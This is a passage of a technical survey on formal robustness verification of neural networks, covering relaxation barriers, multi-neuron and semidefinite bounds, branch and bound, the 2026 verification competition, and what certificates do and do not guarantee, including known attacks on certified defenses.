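For an unstable ReLU, this function has two straight pieces that meet at zero, so its minimum is at l, 0 or u. The points on the ReLU's graph at these inputs are the three corners of the triangle. A linear function on the triangle also has its minimum at a corner, so replacing the exact ReLU with the triangle doesn't change the minimum.

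Salman and colleagues call this common limit a convex relaxation barrier, and they prove the same equality for sigmoid, tanh and some kinds of max pooling. The barrier applies to methods that relax each nonlinear layer separately over a box of pre-activation ranges. Convex relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can give tighter bounds than this limit allows.

### The size of the gap

To measure how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the relaxation's optimum. Their method, LP-ALL, solves linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every neuron and then for the final margins. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they ran LP-GREEDY (the fast dual calculation of Wong and Kolter), PGD attacks, and the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour limit.

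The table gives their bounds on the robust error, which is the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within the budget. Attacks give the lower bounds and certificates give the upper bounds. All the networks have two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, and the first three rows are for the same network.

| Training | ε | PGD | Mixed-integer solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
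|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Plain | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Plain | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the plainly trained network, LP-ALL's certified accuracy is 73.6% at ε = 0.02, 34.3% at 0.03 and 2.1% at 0.05. At 0.05, the network still classifies 46.6% of the images correctly under PGD attack.

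The mixed-integer solver gives a lower bound on how much of this gap comes from the relaxation. At ε = 0.02, it proves that the robust error is at most 13.48%, so at least 12.9% of the test images are robust but get no certificate from LP-ALL. At ε = 0.03, at least 17.0% are. At ε = 0.05, the solver runs out of time on so many images that the true robust error could be anywhere between 53% and 94%, so most of the gap could come from either the relaxation or adversarial examples that PGD missed.

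The relaxation is much tighter for the network with certified training, where the LP-ALL bound is 17.24% and the exact value is 14.45%. But a tight bound does not make a network useful. A network with certified training at ε = 0.4 has an LP-ALL bound of 83.62% and an exact value of 83.17%, but it misclassifies 68% of the unmodified images.

Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with PGD's estimates of the robust radius on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, PGD's estimates were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii after plain or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times after certified training. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times the certified radii. PGD can only overestimate the robust radius, so these ratios are upper limits on how much the relaxation underestimates it.

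The gap was larger in deeper networks. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, PGD's average estimate was 0.081 and LP-ALL's average certified radius was 0.044. With nine such layers, the estimate rose to 0.095, but the certified radius fell to 0.025. This is consistent with losses accumulating from layer to layer, although the deeper network also has more ReLUs that can be unstable.

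### Relaxing several neurons together

The two-ReLU example from the previous section shows how a joint relaxation gets past the barrier. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the outputs of ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.4), so that the margin is $1 - 2z_1 + 1.5z_2$. At ε = 0.7 the triangle relaxation could not certify the input because it allowed the point x = 0.4, $z_1$ = 0.55, $z_2$ = 0, where the margin is −0.1. For every real input in the ball, however, the two outputs also satisfy

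$$1.1\,z_1 \;\le\; 0.4\,x + 0.28 + 0.7\,z_2.$$

The false point violates this inequality, since the left side is 0.605 and the right side is 0.44. Adding the inequality to the two triangles raises the lower bound on the margin to its exact value, 0.05, so the verifier can certify the input.

Grouping unstable ReLUs does not help with $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which has only one. Here the relaxation has to use more than the pre-activation $x_1 - x_2$ to bound the ReLU's output. The output never exceeds $1 - x_2$ because both inputs are at most 1, so the upper bound on the maximum is $x_2 + (1 - x_2) = 1$, which is exact. Mao and colleagues show that the same approach gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1.

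Finding such inequalities for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes them for only a small subset. The method first bounds all neurons with ordinary linear bounds. It then picks the subset with a heuristic that branch and bound normally uses to choose which ReLU to split, since the neurons it picks tend to be those whose relaxation is too loose. It derives joint inequalities for this subset, uses them to tighten the bounds on all neurons, and can repeat the process.

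Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, an existing verifier, and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks. It solved 49% more robustness queries than the basic version of Marabou and reduced the runtime by 17%. They compared it only with other bounding methods inside Marabou, so the result does not show how it compares with the fastest verifiers on graphics processors.

### Semidefinite relaxations

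Another way to relate neurons to one another is to describe the ReLU with products. Its output z satisfies

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z - \hat z \ge 0, \qquad z\,(z - \hat z) = 0,$$

since either z is zero or it equals the pre-activation. Let v be a vector that contains the number 1 and the two nonnegative quantities z and z − ẑ for every neuron. The matrix $V = vv^{\top}$ then contains all their pairwise products. The constraints of the verification problem are linear in the entries of V, and the only nonconvex condition is that V must be the product of one vector with itself.

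A semidefinite relaxation weakens this condition to require only that V be positive semidefinite, meaning that $y^{\top}Vy \ge 0$ for every vector y. V has entries for products of different neurons' values, so the relaxation constrains those neurons jointly.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) use a tighter version in *(DNN)²*, the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which also requires every entry of V to be nonnegative. This condition is valid because the entries stand for products of nonnegative numbers. Requiring V = BBᵀ for some matrix B without negative entries is stronger still and leaves no gap, but even checking whether a given matrix has this form is NP-hard.

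The doubly nonnegative relaxation is hard to solve mainly because of its size. The number of entries in V grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the standard algorithms need on the order of n³ operations per step for an n-by-n matrix. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues write V as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, which leaves far fewer unknowns. But the smaller problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum above the global one. A verifier that used this value as a lower bound could certify an input that isn't robust. They therefore also look for a proof that the solution is the global minimum of the full relaxation.

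On 100 ReLU networks, the tighter method's bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the ordinary semidefinite relaxation often left large gaps. The tighter method's runtime grew roughly linearly with network size in the tests, while the standard algorithm's grew cubically.

### Tighter bounds for ℓ2 budgets

Semidefinite methods have brought large gains for perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the change. The allowed inputs then form a ball, which box-shaped bounds fit badly. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the factor is 28.

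In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of loss. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the possible pre-activations in a larger, simpler shape. Functional loss comes from choosing linear bounds that are not the best possible over that shape. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, encloses the pre-activations in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. When a weight matrix rotates and stretches an ellipsoid, the smallest axis-aligned ellipsoid that contains the result can be much larger than it in some directions.

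The new method keeps the turned and stretched shape and optimizes the slopes of the linear bounds for it, which reduces the functional loss. An exact treatment would need a large semidefinite constraint at every step, so Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with the other entries in its row. This is safe because any solution that satisfies the stricter condition also satisfies the original constraint. Graphics processors can also evaluate the stricter condition quickly.

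The table gives the certified accuracy for four convolutional networks. α-CROWN is CROWN with optimized slopes, and β-CROWN adds branch and bound. The last column gives the accuracy under PGD attack, which is an upper bound on the certified accuracy from any sound verifier.

| Network and training | ℓ2 budget | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with branch and bound | PGD |
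|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 0.15 | 3% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 8/255 | 5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

The adversarially trained MNIST network is robust and correct on at least 96.5% of the images, so α-CROWN's certified accuracy of zero was almost entirely due to the verifier rather than the network. Chiu and colleagues also found that the methods gave similar margins at small budgets and that the new method's advantage grew with the budget. These results may not carry over to ℓ∞ budgets, where the input set is itself a box and ordinary linear bounds already fit it well.

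### What remains impossible

Mao and colleagues proved that relaxing all the neurons of a layer together does not always make a convex relaxation exact. They studied the most precise relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which takes the smallest convex set for all the layer's neurons jointly.

A small network shows why. It has two inputs between −1 and 1, and its first hidden layer computes

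$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), although no input produces it. Suppose the later layers compute the margin $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1| - 0.5$. Its true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust on the whole square. But the margin at the midpoint is −0.5, so the verifier can't issue a certificate. Constraints on the later layers can't exclude the midpoint, because those layers would output −0.5 if u were (1, 1).

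Larger weights in the output layer can make the error arbitrarily large. Handling several layers at once doesn't solve the problem either. If a relaxation handles any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% at once, Mao and colleagues can insert layers that pass their values on unchanged to build a deeper network on which the relaxation fails. They call this the universal convex barrier and formalized all the proofs in the proof checker Lean.

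A relaxation that handles all layers jointly can still be exact. The matrix relaxation with V = BBᵀ avoids the barrier this way, but it is NP-hard to solve. Rewriting the network can also give exact bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact output bounds. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, which requires knowing that range in advance, so it can't be used for verification. It does show that any piecewise linear function a ReLU network can compute is also computed by some network with exact bounds under a multi-neuron relaxation, which is not true for the triangle relaxation. Mao and colleagues suggest that certified training might therefore work better with multi-neuron relaxations.

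### Branch and bound

Branch and bound overcomes the barrier by splitting an unstable ReLU into two cases, active and inactive. The ReLU is stable in each case, so it needs no triangle relaxation, and the added condition can also tighten the bounds on other neurons.

In the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.7, splitting on the first ReLU separates x < 0 from x ≥ 0. For x < 0, the margin is 1. For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs exactly x, but the second is still unstable. If the second ReLU's lower slope is α, the linear bound has a minimum of −0.4 + 0.45α. Optimizing the slope gives α = 1 and a minimum of 0.05, which proves the input robust after one split. CROWN's area rule sets α = 0, which gives −0.4, so the verifier would have to split again.

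Branch and bound takes exponential time in the worst case because the number of cases can double with each further split. Better relaxations can reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound with the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation never needs more cases than with a single-neuron relaxation, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. However, each case takes longer to bound with the multi-neuron relaxation.

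Verifiers can also save time by not bounding some of the intermediate cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, examined how α,β-CROWN's lower bound changes from one split to the next. The bound can fall because the verifier optimizes the slopes afresh in each case. On four of the five networks, however, at least 97% of the paths through the tree of cases showed no fall, compared with 72% on the fifth.

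If the bound nearly always rises, a verifier can search for the point where it becomes positive. The method of Ren and colleagues splits several ReLUs at once and checks the resulting case. If the proof succeeds, it goes back to look for a provable case with fewer splits, which would cover more of the ball. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, this reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

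### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition for neural network verifiers tests these ideas on a wide range of problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools, which the organizers ran on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool received 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each incorrect result. The best tools combined branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

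α,β-CROWN won again. In the main track it solved 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also uses extra linear inequalities, called cutting planes, to tighten its relaxation, and mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108 problems. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which means that an AI system wrote the code from their instructions.

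Some tools gave wrong answers, even though their methods are sound in theory. The organizers counted 955 results from Agate, an early version of a new tool, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, along with 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. The organizers generally don't know the correct answers in advance, so they reject a claimed proof when another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. The organizers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

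One set of problems in the competition used six convolutional networks that had undergone certified training, which usually makes verification easier. Its designers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs with more classes. They then selected 60 problems of varying difficulty, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds.

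## What a certificate states and what it leaves open

Even a correct proof covers only a narrow claim. When a verifier certifies an input x at budget ε, it has shown that

$$\forall x' : \; \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_j f_j(x') = \arg\max_j f_j(x).$$

In this statement, the network f, the input x, the norm and the budget are fixed, and only x′ varies. A certificate for one test image therefore gives no guarantee for other images or for a retrained network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained networks that differed only in their random seed and found that the number of certified images varied widely. The statement also does not include the true class of x.

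### True label and predicted label

Wong and Kolter derive two guarantees from their lower bound on the margin. Corollary 1 applies to the margin between the true label and each other class. If the bound is positive for every other class, the network assigns the true label to every input in the ball, including x itself. They call the share of test inputs without this certificate the robust error, and no attack within the budget can cause a higher error rate on the test set. The certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with the certificate. Their MNIST network with certified training misclassified 1.80% of unmodified test images and 4.11% under PGD attack at ε = 0.1. Its robust error was 5.82%, so its certified accuracy was 94.18%.

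Corollary 1 requires labeled data, but Corollary 2 measures the margin from the predicted class, so a deployed system can check it on any input x. It guarantees that x is not an adversarial example, meaning that nobody produced x by changing a correctly classified input x* by at most ε to cause an error. Because distance is symmetric, any such x* would lie in the ε-ball around x, where the network predicts the same class everywhere. If that prediction is correct for x*, it is also correct for x, unless the change altered what the image shows.

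A certified prediction can still be wrong. The network may misclassify an unmodified image, or an attacker may have moved a correctly classified image by more than ε. A change within ε may also have altered the true class.

Wong and Kolter suggest using Corollary 2 as a detector that flags every input without a certificate. It catches every adversarial example within the budget, but it also flags harmless inputs. Their MNIST network with certified training classified 98.20% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 94.18%, so the detector would flag 4.02% of the test images even though the prediction was right. An MNIST network with standard training had a robust error bound of 100%, so the detector would flag every correctly classified image.

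The two corollaries are equivalent for correctly classified inputs, but a misclassified input can satisfy only Corollary 2. The certified incorrect ratio (CIR) is the share of test inputs that are misclassified but certified, and the certified fraction is the CIR plus the certified accuracy.

### Wrong with a certificate, robust without one

A prediction can be stable without being correct. If a network outputs the same class for every input, any reasonable verifier certifies every input at every budget. On a test set with ten equally common classes, this network's certified fraction is 100% and its accuracy is 10%. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong at a single input x, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong nearby. They add that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer when the network runs, which no current method comes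 close to providing. How often certified predictions are correct in practice has to be measured.

An input can also be robust without having a certificate, as in the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.7. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network with standard training may have many such inputs. Under a PGD attack at ε = 0.1, it still classified 18.32% of the test images correctly, but the verifier certified none of them. A missing certificate is weak evidence that a prediction is unstable, especially for a network without certified training.

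### When the true class changes inside the ball

Robustness is desirable only as long as every image in the ball belongs to the same class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image people would assign to a different class. If a network classifies x correctly and a verifier certifies it at a budget of ε*(x) or more, the certificate proves that the network misclassifies at least one image in the ball.

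To find such images for MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues looked for images of other digits that were close to the original, allowing small rotations and shifts. They also made some images by hand. People then labeled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At ε = 0.3, the automated method succeeded for 21% of the images and the manual one for 26%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

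They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automatically made images and on 12% of those made by hand. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed that the network would keep its original answer on images that people now saw as a different digit. Among the networks tested, the more robust ones disagreed with people more often.

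Choosing a smaller budget helps, but no single budget suits every image, because pixel distance is a poor measure of what an image shows. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by the same ℓ2 distance as adding random noise. A network whose prediction stays the same under every change of that size must give both photographs the same label. They prove that a distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of other classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image correctly by finding its nearest labeled neighbor.

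Verifiers can also report a failure where the network's prediction is reasonable. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN. In one, the original image was labeled 0 but also resembled a 6, and the network changed its prediction from 0 to 6. After manually checking the results for one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, they counted 79 of 695 counterexamples as reasonable changes of this kind, or 11.4% (the paper gives 12.86%). For a CIFAR-10 network, the count was 35 of 615, or 5.7%.

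Afzal and colleagues propose a weaker requirement that lets the prediction change, but only to a class that several other classifiers rate as plausible for the original image. For a four-layer MNIST network, this raised the number of verified images at ε = 0.03 from 518 to 551. The guarantee then depends on the outputs of those other classifiers, which can also be wrong.

### Spoofed certificates

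An attacker can aim for an input that is both misclassified and certified. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack for this purpose. Like PGD, the attack adjusts the pixels step by step, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. To keep the image looking natural, it penalizes abrupt differences in the change between neighboring pixels, large shifts in overall color, and different changes to the red, green and blue channels. The change looks like a smooth shift in lighting and can be much larger than ε, so the attacker can move the image far enough into the region of a wrong class that the verifier finds no other class nearby.

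Such a certificate does not contradict Corollary 2, since the original image lies outside the ball. Ghiasi and colleagues call it "spoofed" because its statement is true but a user may take it as evidence that nobody has tampered with the image.

The attack targeted both CROWN-IBP and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a certified ℓ2 radius from how strongly the results agree. With smoothing on CIFAR-10, the manipulated images had larger average radii than natural ones at all four noise levels (0.22 compared with 0.14 at the lowest), so a large radius does not reliably show that an image is genuine. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average radii were about equal at the lowest noise level (0.31 and 0.30), but at the highest the manipulated images had clearly smaller ones (0.64 compared with 1.04).

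Certificates can help an attacker, because a certified radius rules out all adversarial changes up to that size and the attacker need not search there. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses certificates to find small adversarial changes. It found the smaller change 74% more often than comparable attacks did and reduced the median size by more than 10%. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that users who hear of "guaranteed" robustness may expect more security than certificates provide.

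### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Deployed networks compute with floating-point numbers, whose limited precision can make the result depend on the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic the 1 is lost in the first addition and the result is 0, whereas in 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. Computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first gives 1 in both. Software libraries and graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and the order can change from one run to the next. The same weights can thus produce slightly different functions on different machines, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not cover any of them.

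Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this discrepancy to attack the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They started with an image that the verifier had certified and dimmed it until the verifier only just found it robust. They then used the solver to find a point in the ball where the margin was almost zero. They made random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to this point, keeping those that lowered the margin computed by the deployed program, until the predicted class changed.

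The experiment tested the attack on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing convolutions on CPUs and GPUs. The attack found a counterexample inside the supposedly safe ball in 82 of 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. The most vulnerable implementation, which used a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The looseness of the relaxation gave some protection against rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its looser lower bound on the margin was no longer positive. This protection disappears if the attacker can also choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network whose first logit was exactly zero throughout the ball in real arithmetic and whose second was always 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified it, but rounding errors raised the first logit above the second in all five implementations.

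Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of the images in the main attack to bring them close to the limit. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images. For an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly when the proved margin is tiny. The largest margin that Jia and Rinard's search overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. They caution that requiring a somewhat larger margin or budget does not restore the guarantee, because nobody has proved how large the rounding error can be.

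Szász and colleagues show that a malicious developer can make the discrepancy between the verifier's calculation and the deployed network's as large as desired. Their networks use sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose computed result can depend on the machine's precision or order of operations, to behave normally during verification and change their predictions after deployment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still compute a different function from the one verified.

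*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that some counterexamples gave different outputs when the organizers replayed them on other hardware, and no longer violated the property. It also gives a second ranking with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, in which two tools swapped places.

With a tolerance, one tool may prove the original property while another finds a counterexample only to the relaxed one. In 2026, the organizers therefore required the input to meet its constraints exactly and ran the network in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample could not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the network is implemented.

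One alternative is to verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on 912 tasks, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the tasks and a wrong one for 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

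Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the error, and the verifier and the deployed network compute the same function. The network must be designed for such coarse values. For ordinary networks, a verifier can instead widen its bounds to allow for rounding, as GPUPoly does, but this requires knowing how the deployed program performs its calculations.

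### Rotation, shearing and scaling

Moving an object slightly can produce a large pixel distance between the two images. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1. A ball of that radius around a black-and-white image contains every possible image. Wong and Kolter list rotations and translations among the attacks that norm bounds do not capture.

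A certificate for rotation needs a different statement. If $T_\theta(x)$ is the image x rotated by the angle θ, the goal is to prove that

$$\arg\max_j f_j(T_\theta(x)) = \arg\max_j f_j(x) \quad \text{for every } |\theta| \le \theta_0.$$

The budget θ₀ is now an angle; for shearing or scaling it would be a shear or scale factor. The rotated images form a curve in pixel space, which is usually not convex. A verifier can enclose the curve in a convex set and prove that the prediction stays the same throughout that set. The simplest such set is a box in which each pixel can take any value between its minimum and maximum during the rotation. Linear bounds work on this box almost unchanged, with the center of the box replacing x and $\sum_i r_i |w_i|$ replacing $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $r_i$ is half the width of pixel i's range.

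The proof is valid only if the box contains the images for all angles up to θ₀. Checking a sample of angles can miss a pixel's extreme value between two of them. The box also contains images that no rotation produces, so the verifier loses precision before the first ReLU. Suppose a bright dot slides from one pixel to the next, giving the images (1 − t, t) for t between 0 and 1, and the network's margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$. The margin is 0.5 for all these images, but the box also contains the image with both pixels black, where the margin is −0.5, so the verifier can't certify the movement. The line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is also convex and contains only these images, so using it instead of the box gives the exact margin.

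Two sets of problems in the 2026 competition go beyond norm balls. One concerns the movement of a camera in a room and gives lower and upper limits for each pixel of a 32-by-56 image. Ladner and colleagues give movements of a hundredth of a millimeter and 0.00025 degrees as examples. The other concerns sheared MNIST digits and places a generative network in front of the classifier. The generative network produces the distorted image from the original and a few numbers that describe the distortion, and the verifier considers a ball around those numbers instead of around the pixels. This avoids enclosing the images in a box, but the certificate covers only the distortions that the generative network produces, which may differ from real shearing.

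## Why the certified fraction falls as the budget grows

Every test input has a certified radius, the largest budget at which a given verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same. The certified fraction at ε is the share of test inputs whose certified radius is at least ε. For N inputs with certified radii $r_1, \dots, r_N$,

$$C(\varepsilon) = \frac{\#\{i : r_i \ge \varepsilon\}}{N} = 1 - F(\varepsilon),$$

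where F(ε) is the share of inputs with a certified radius below ε. F is the cumulative distribution of the radii, so the curve falls fastest at budgets where many inputs have their radius. Suppose five inputs have certified radii of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07. The certified fraction is 100% up to a budget of 0.01, then 80% up to 0.02, 40% up to 0.04, 20% up to 0.07, and zero beyond that. The area under this curve is 0.032, which is the average radius, because each input adds a strip with a height of one fifth and a length equal to its radius.

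*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting robustness against the budget instead of reporting it for a single budget. Its robustness curve gives the share of inputs for which the network gives a wrong answer somewhere in the ball, so it starts at the ordinary test error. Its margin curve ignores the true labels and gives the share of inputs whose prediction changes somewhere in the ball, so it starts at zero. One minus the margin curve is the robust fraction, which is an upper limit on the certified fraction.

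### Budgets too small to switch a ReLU

At very small budgets, a good relaxation loses nothing. While every ReLU keeps its state throughout the ball, the network is affine there, which means that each logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixels. Let $m_j(x)$ be the margin against rival class j, and let $g_j$ be its gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel. Then

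$$m_j(x') = m_j(x) + g_j \cdot (x' - x).$$

Within the ball, this margin can fall by at most $\varepsilon \lVert g_j \rVert_1$, so it reaches zero at a budget of $m_j(x) / \lVert g_j \rVert_1$.

The formula holds only until some ReLU switches between active and inactive. Pre-activations are affine in this region too. If ReLU k has the pre-activation $\hat z_k$ at x, with gradient $v_k$, it cannot switch before the budget reaches $|\hat z_k| / \lVert v_k \rVert_1$. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the smallest of these numbers over all ReLUs. The robust radius is then at least

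$$\min\left(\varepsilon_0,\; \min_j \frac{m_j(x)}{\lVert g_j \rVert_1}\right).$$

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the second number is the exact robust radius if it is no larger than the first. The nearest point where the prediction changes is either inside the affine region, where the formula gives its distance, or outside it, at a distance of at least $\varepsilon_0$. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) uses the same two cases to prove a bound for ℓ2 distances.

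Below $\varepsilon_0$, the triangle relaxation and the linear bounds both give the exact smallest margin. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) notes that DeepPoly's bounds lose precision only at unstable ReLUs. Interval bounds, however, can be loose even in an affine network. For example, the sum (x + 10) + (10 − x) is always 20, but interval bounds around x = 0 allow anything from 20 − 2ε to 20 + 2ε.

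The two-ReLU example from earlier sections shows how much the formula can underestimate the radius. Its margin is

$$m(x) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.4).$$

At the input x = 0.2, the margin is 0.6 and its gradient is −2, so the margin would reach zero at a budget of 0.3 if the network stayed affine. But both ReLUs can switch at a budget of 0.2, so the formula guarantees a radius of only 0.2. The triangle relaxation certifies the input up to a budget of about 0.524, and the robust radius is 0.6.

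The bound can be exact even when ReLUs are unstable. For budgets between 0.2 and 0.4, both ReLUs in this example are unstable, yet the smallest margin in the relaxation equals the true one, 0.3 − 0.5ε. The worst point is at the upper end of the ball, where the upper line of the first triangle meets the ReLU's graph. Above 0.4, the worst point of the relaxation moves to x = 0.4, inside the ball, and the relaxation's smallest margin falls below the true one. At ε = 0.5, the smallest true margin is 0.05, and the relaxation gives 0.02.

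### What changes as more ReLUs become unstable

A neuron in the first layer has some pre-activation c at the input x and ranges over c ± ρ in the ball, where $\rho = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ grows in proportion to the budget. Its ReLU becomes unstable once ρ exceeds |c|. The triangle's largest error, at a pre-activation of zero, is then

$$\frac{-ul}{u - l} = \frac{\rho^2 - c^2}{2\rho}.$$

This error is zero when the ReLU first becomes unstable and approaches ρ/2 at large budgets. As the budget grows, each triangle gradually gets looser and the number of triangles increases. Errors from earlier layers widen the bounds further in later layers.

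The lower bound on the margin is the smallest true margin minus the relaxation's error, so an input is certified only if its smallest true margin is larger than the error. As the budget grows, the smallest true margin shrinks and the error usually increases. *Cascading Robustness Verification* similarly explains that loose relaxations miss more robust inputs at larger budgets because the ball comes closer to the decision boundary.

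The robust fraction and the certified fraction are both 100% at a budget of zero. Both are near zero at large budgets, because a large enough ball contains images of every class, and only a network that assigns every image the same class would be robust on it. The gap between the two fractions is therefore widest at intermediate budgets. For the plainly trained MNIST network of Salman and colleagues, for example, the gap grew between ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.03.

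Training determines where the steep part of the curve lies. Wong and Kolter computed certified radii for all MNIST test images. After standard training, the correctly classified images had radii of around 0.007. After certified training with a budget of 0.1, the typical radius was about 0.1. This is expected, since the training is designed to produce certificates at exactly that budget, and larger radii bring no further benefit.

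Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, saw a similar effect in curves estimated with attacks. For networks trained for a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the slope changed at about 0.1. They consider this a possible sign of overfitting to the budget, because training can push the decision boundary just beyond the chosen distance, which gives a good result at that budget but little protection at larger budgets.

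### When a verifier fails at a smaller budget and succeeds at a larger one

A network that is robust at one budget is robust at every smaller one, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Certificates from the triangle relaxation have the same property. The triangle's two lower edges do not depend on the pre-activation bounds, and its upper edge is a chord of the ReLU's graph. Since the ReLU is convex, a chord over a wider interval lies on or above a chord over a narrower one. A larger budget therefore gives a triangle that contains the old one, so the smallest margin cannot increase. The same argument, applied one layer at a time, shows that the pre-activation bounds cannot tighten as the budget grows, provided the verifier also computes them with the triangle relaxation.

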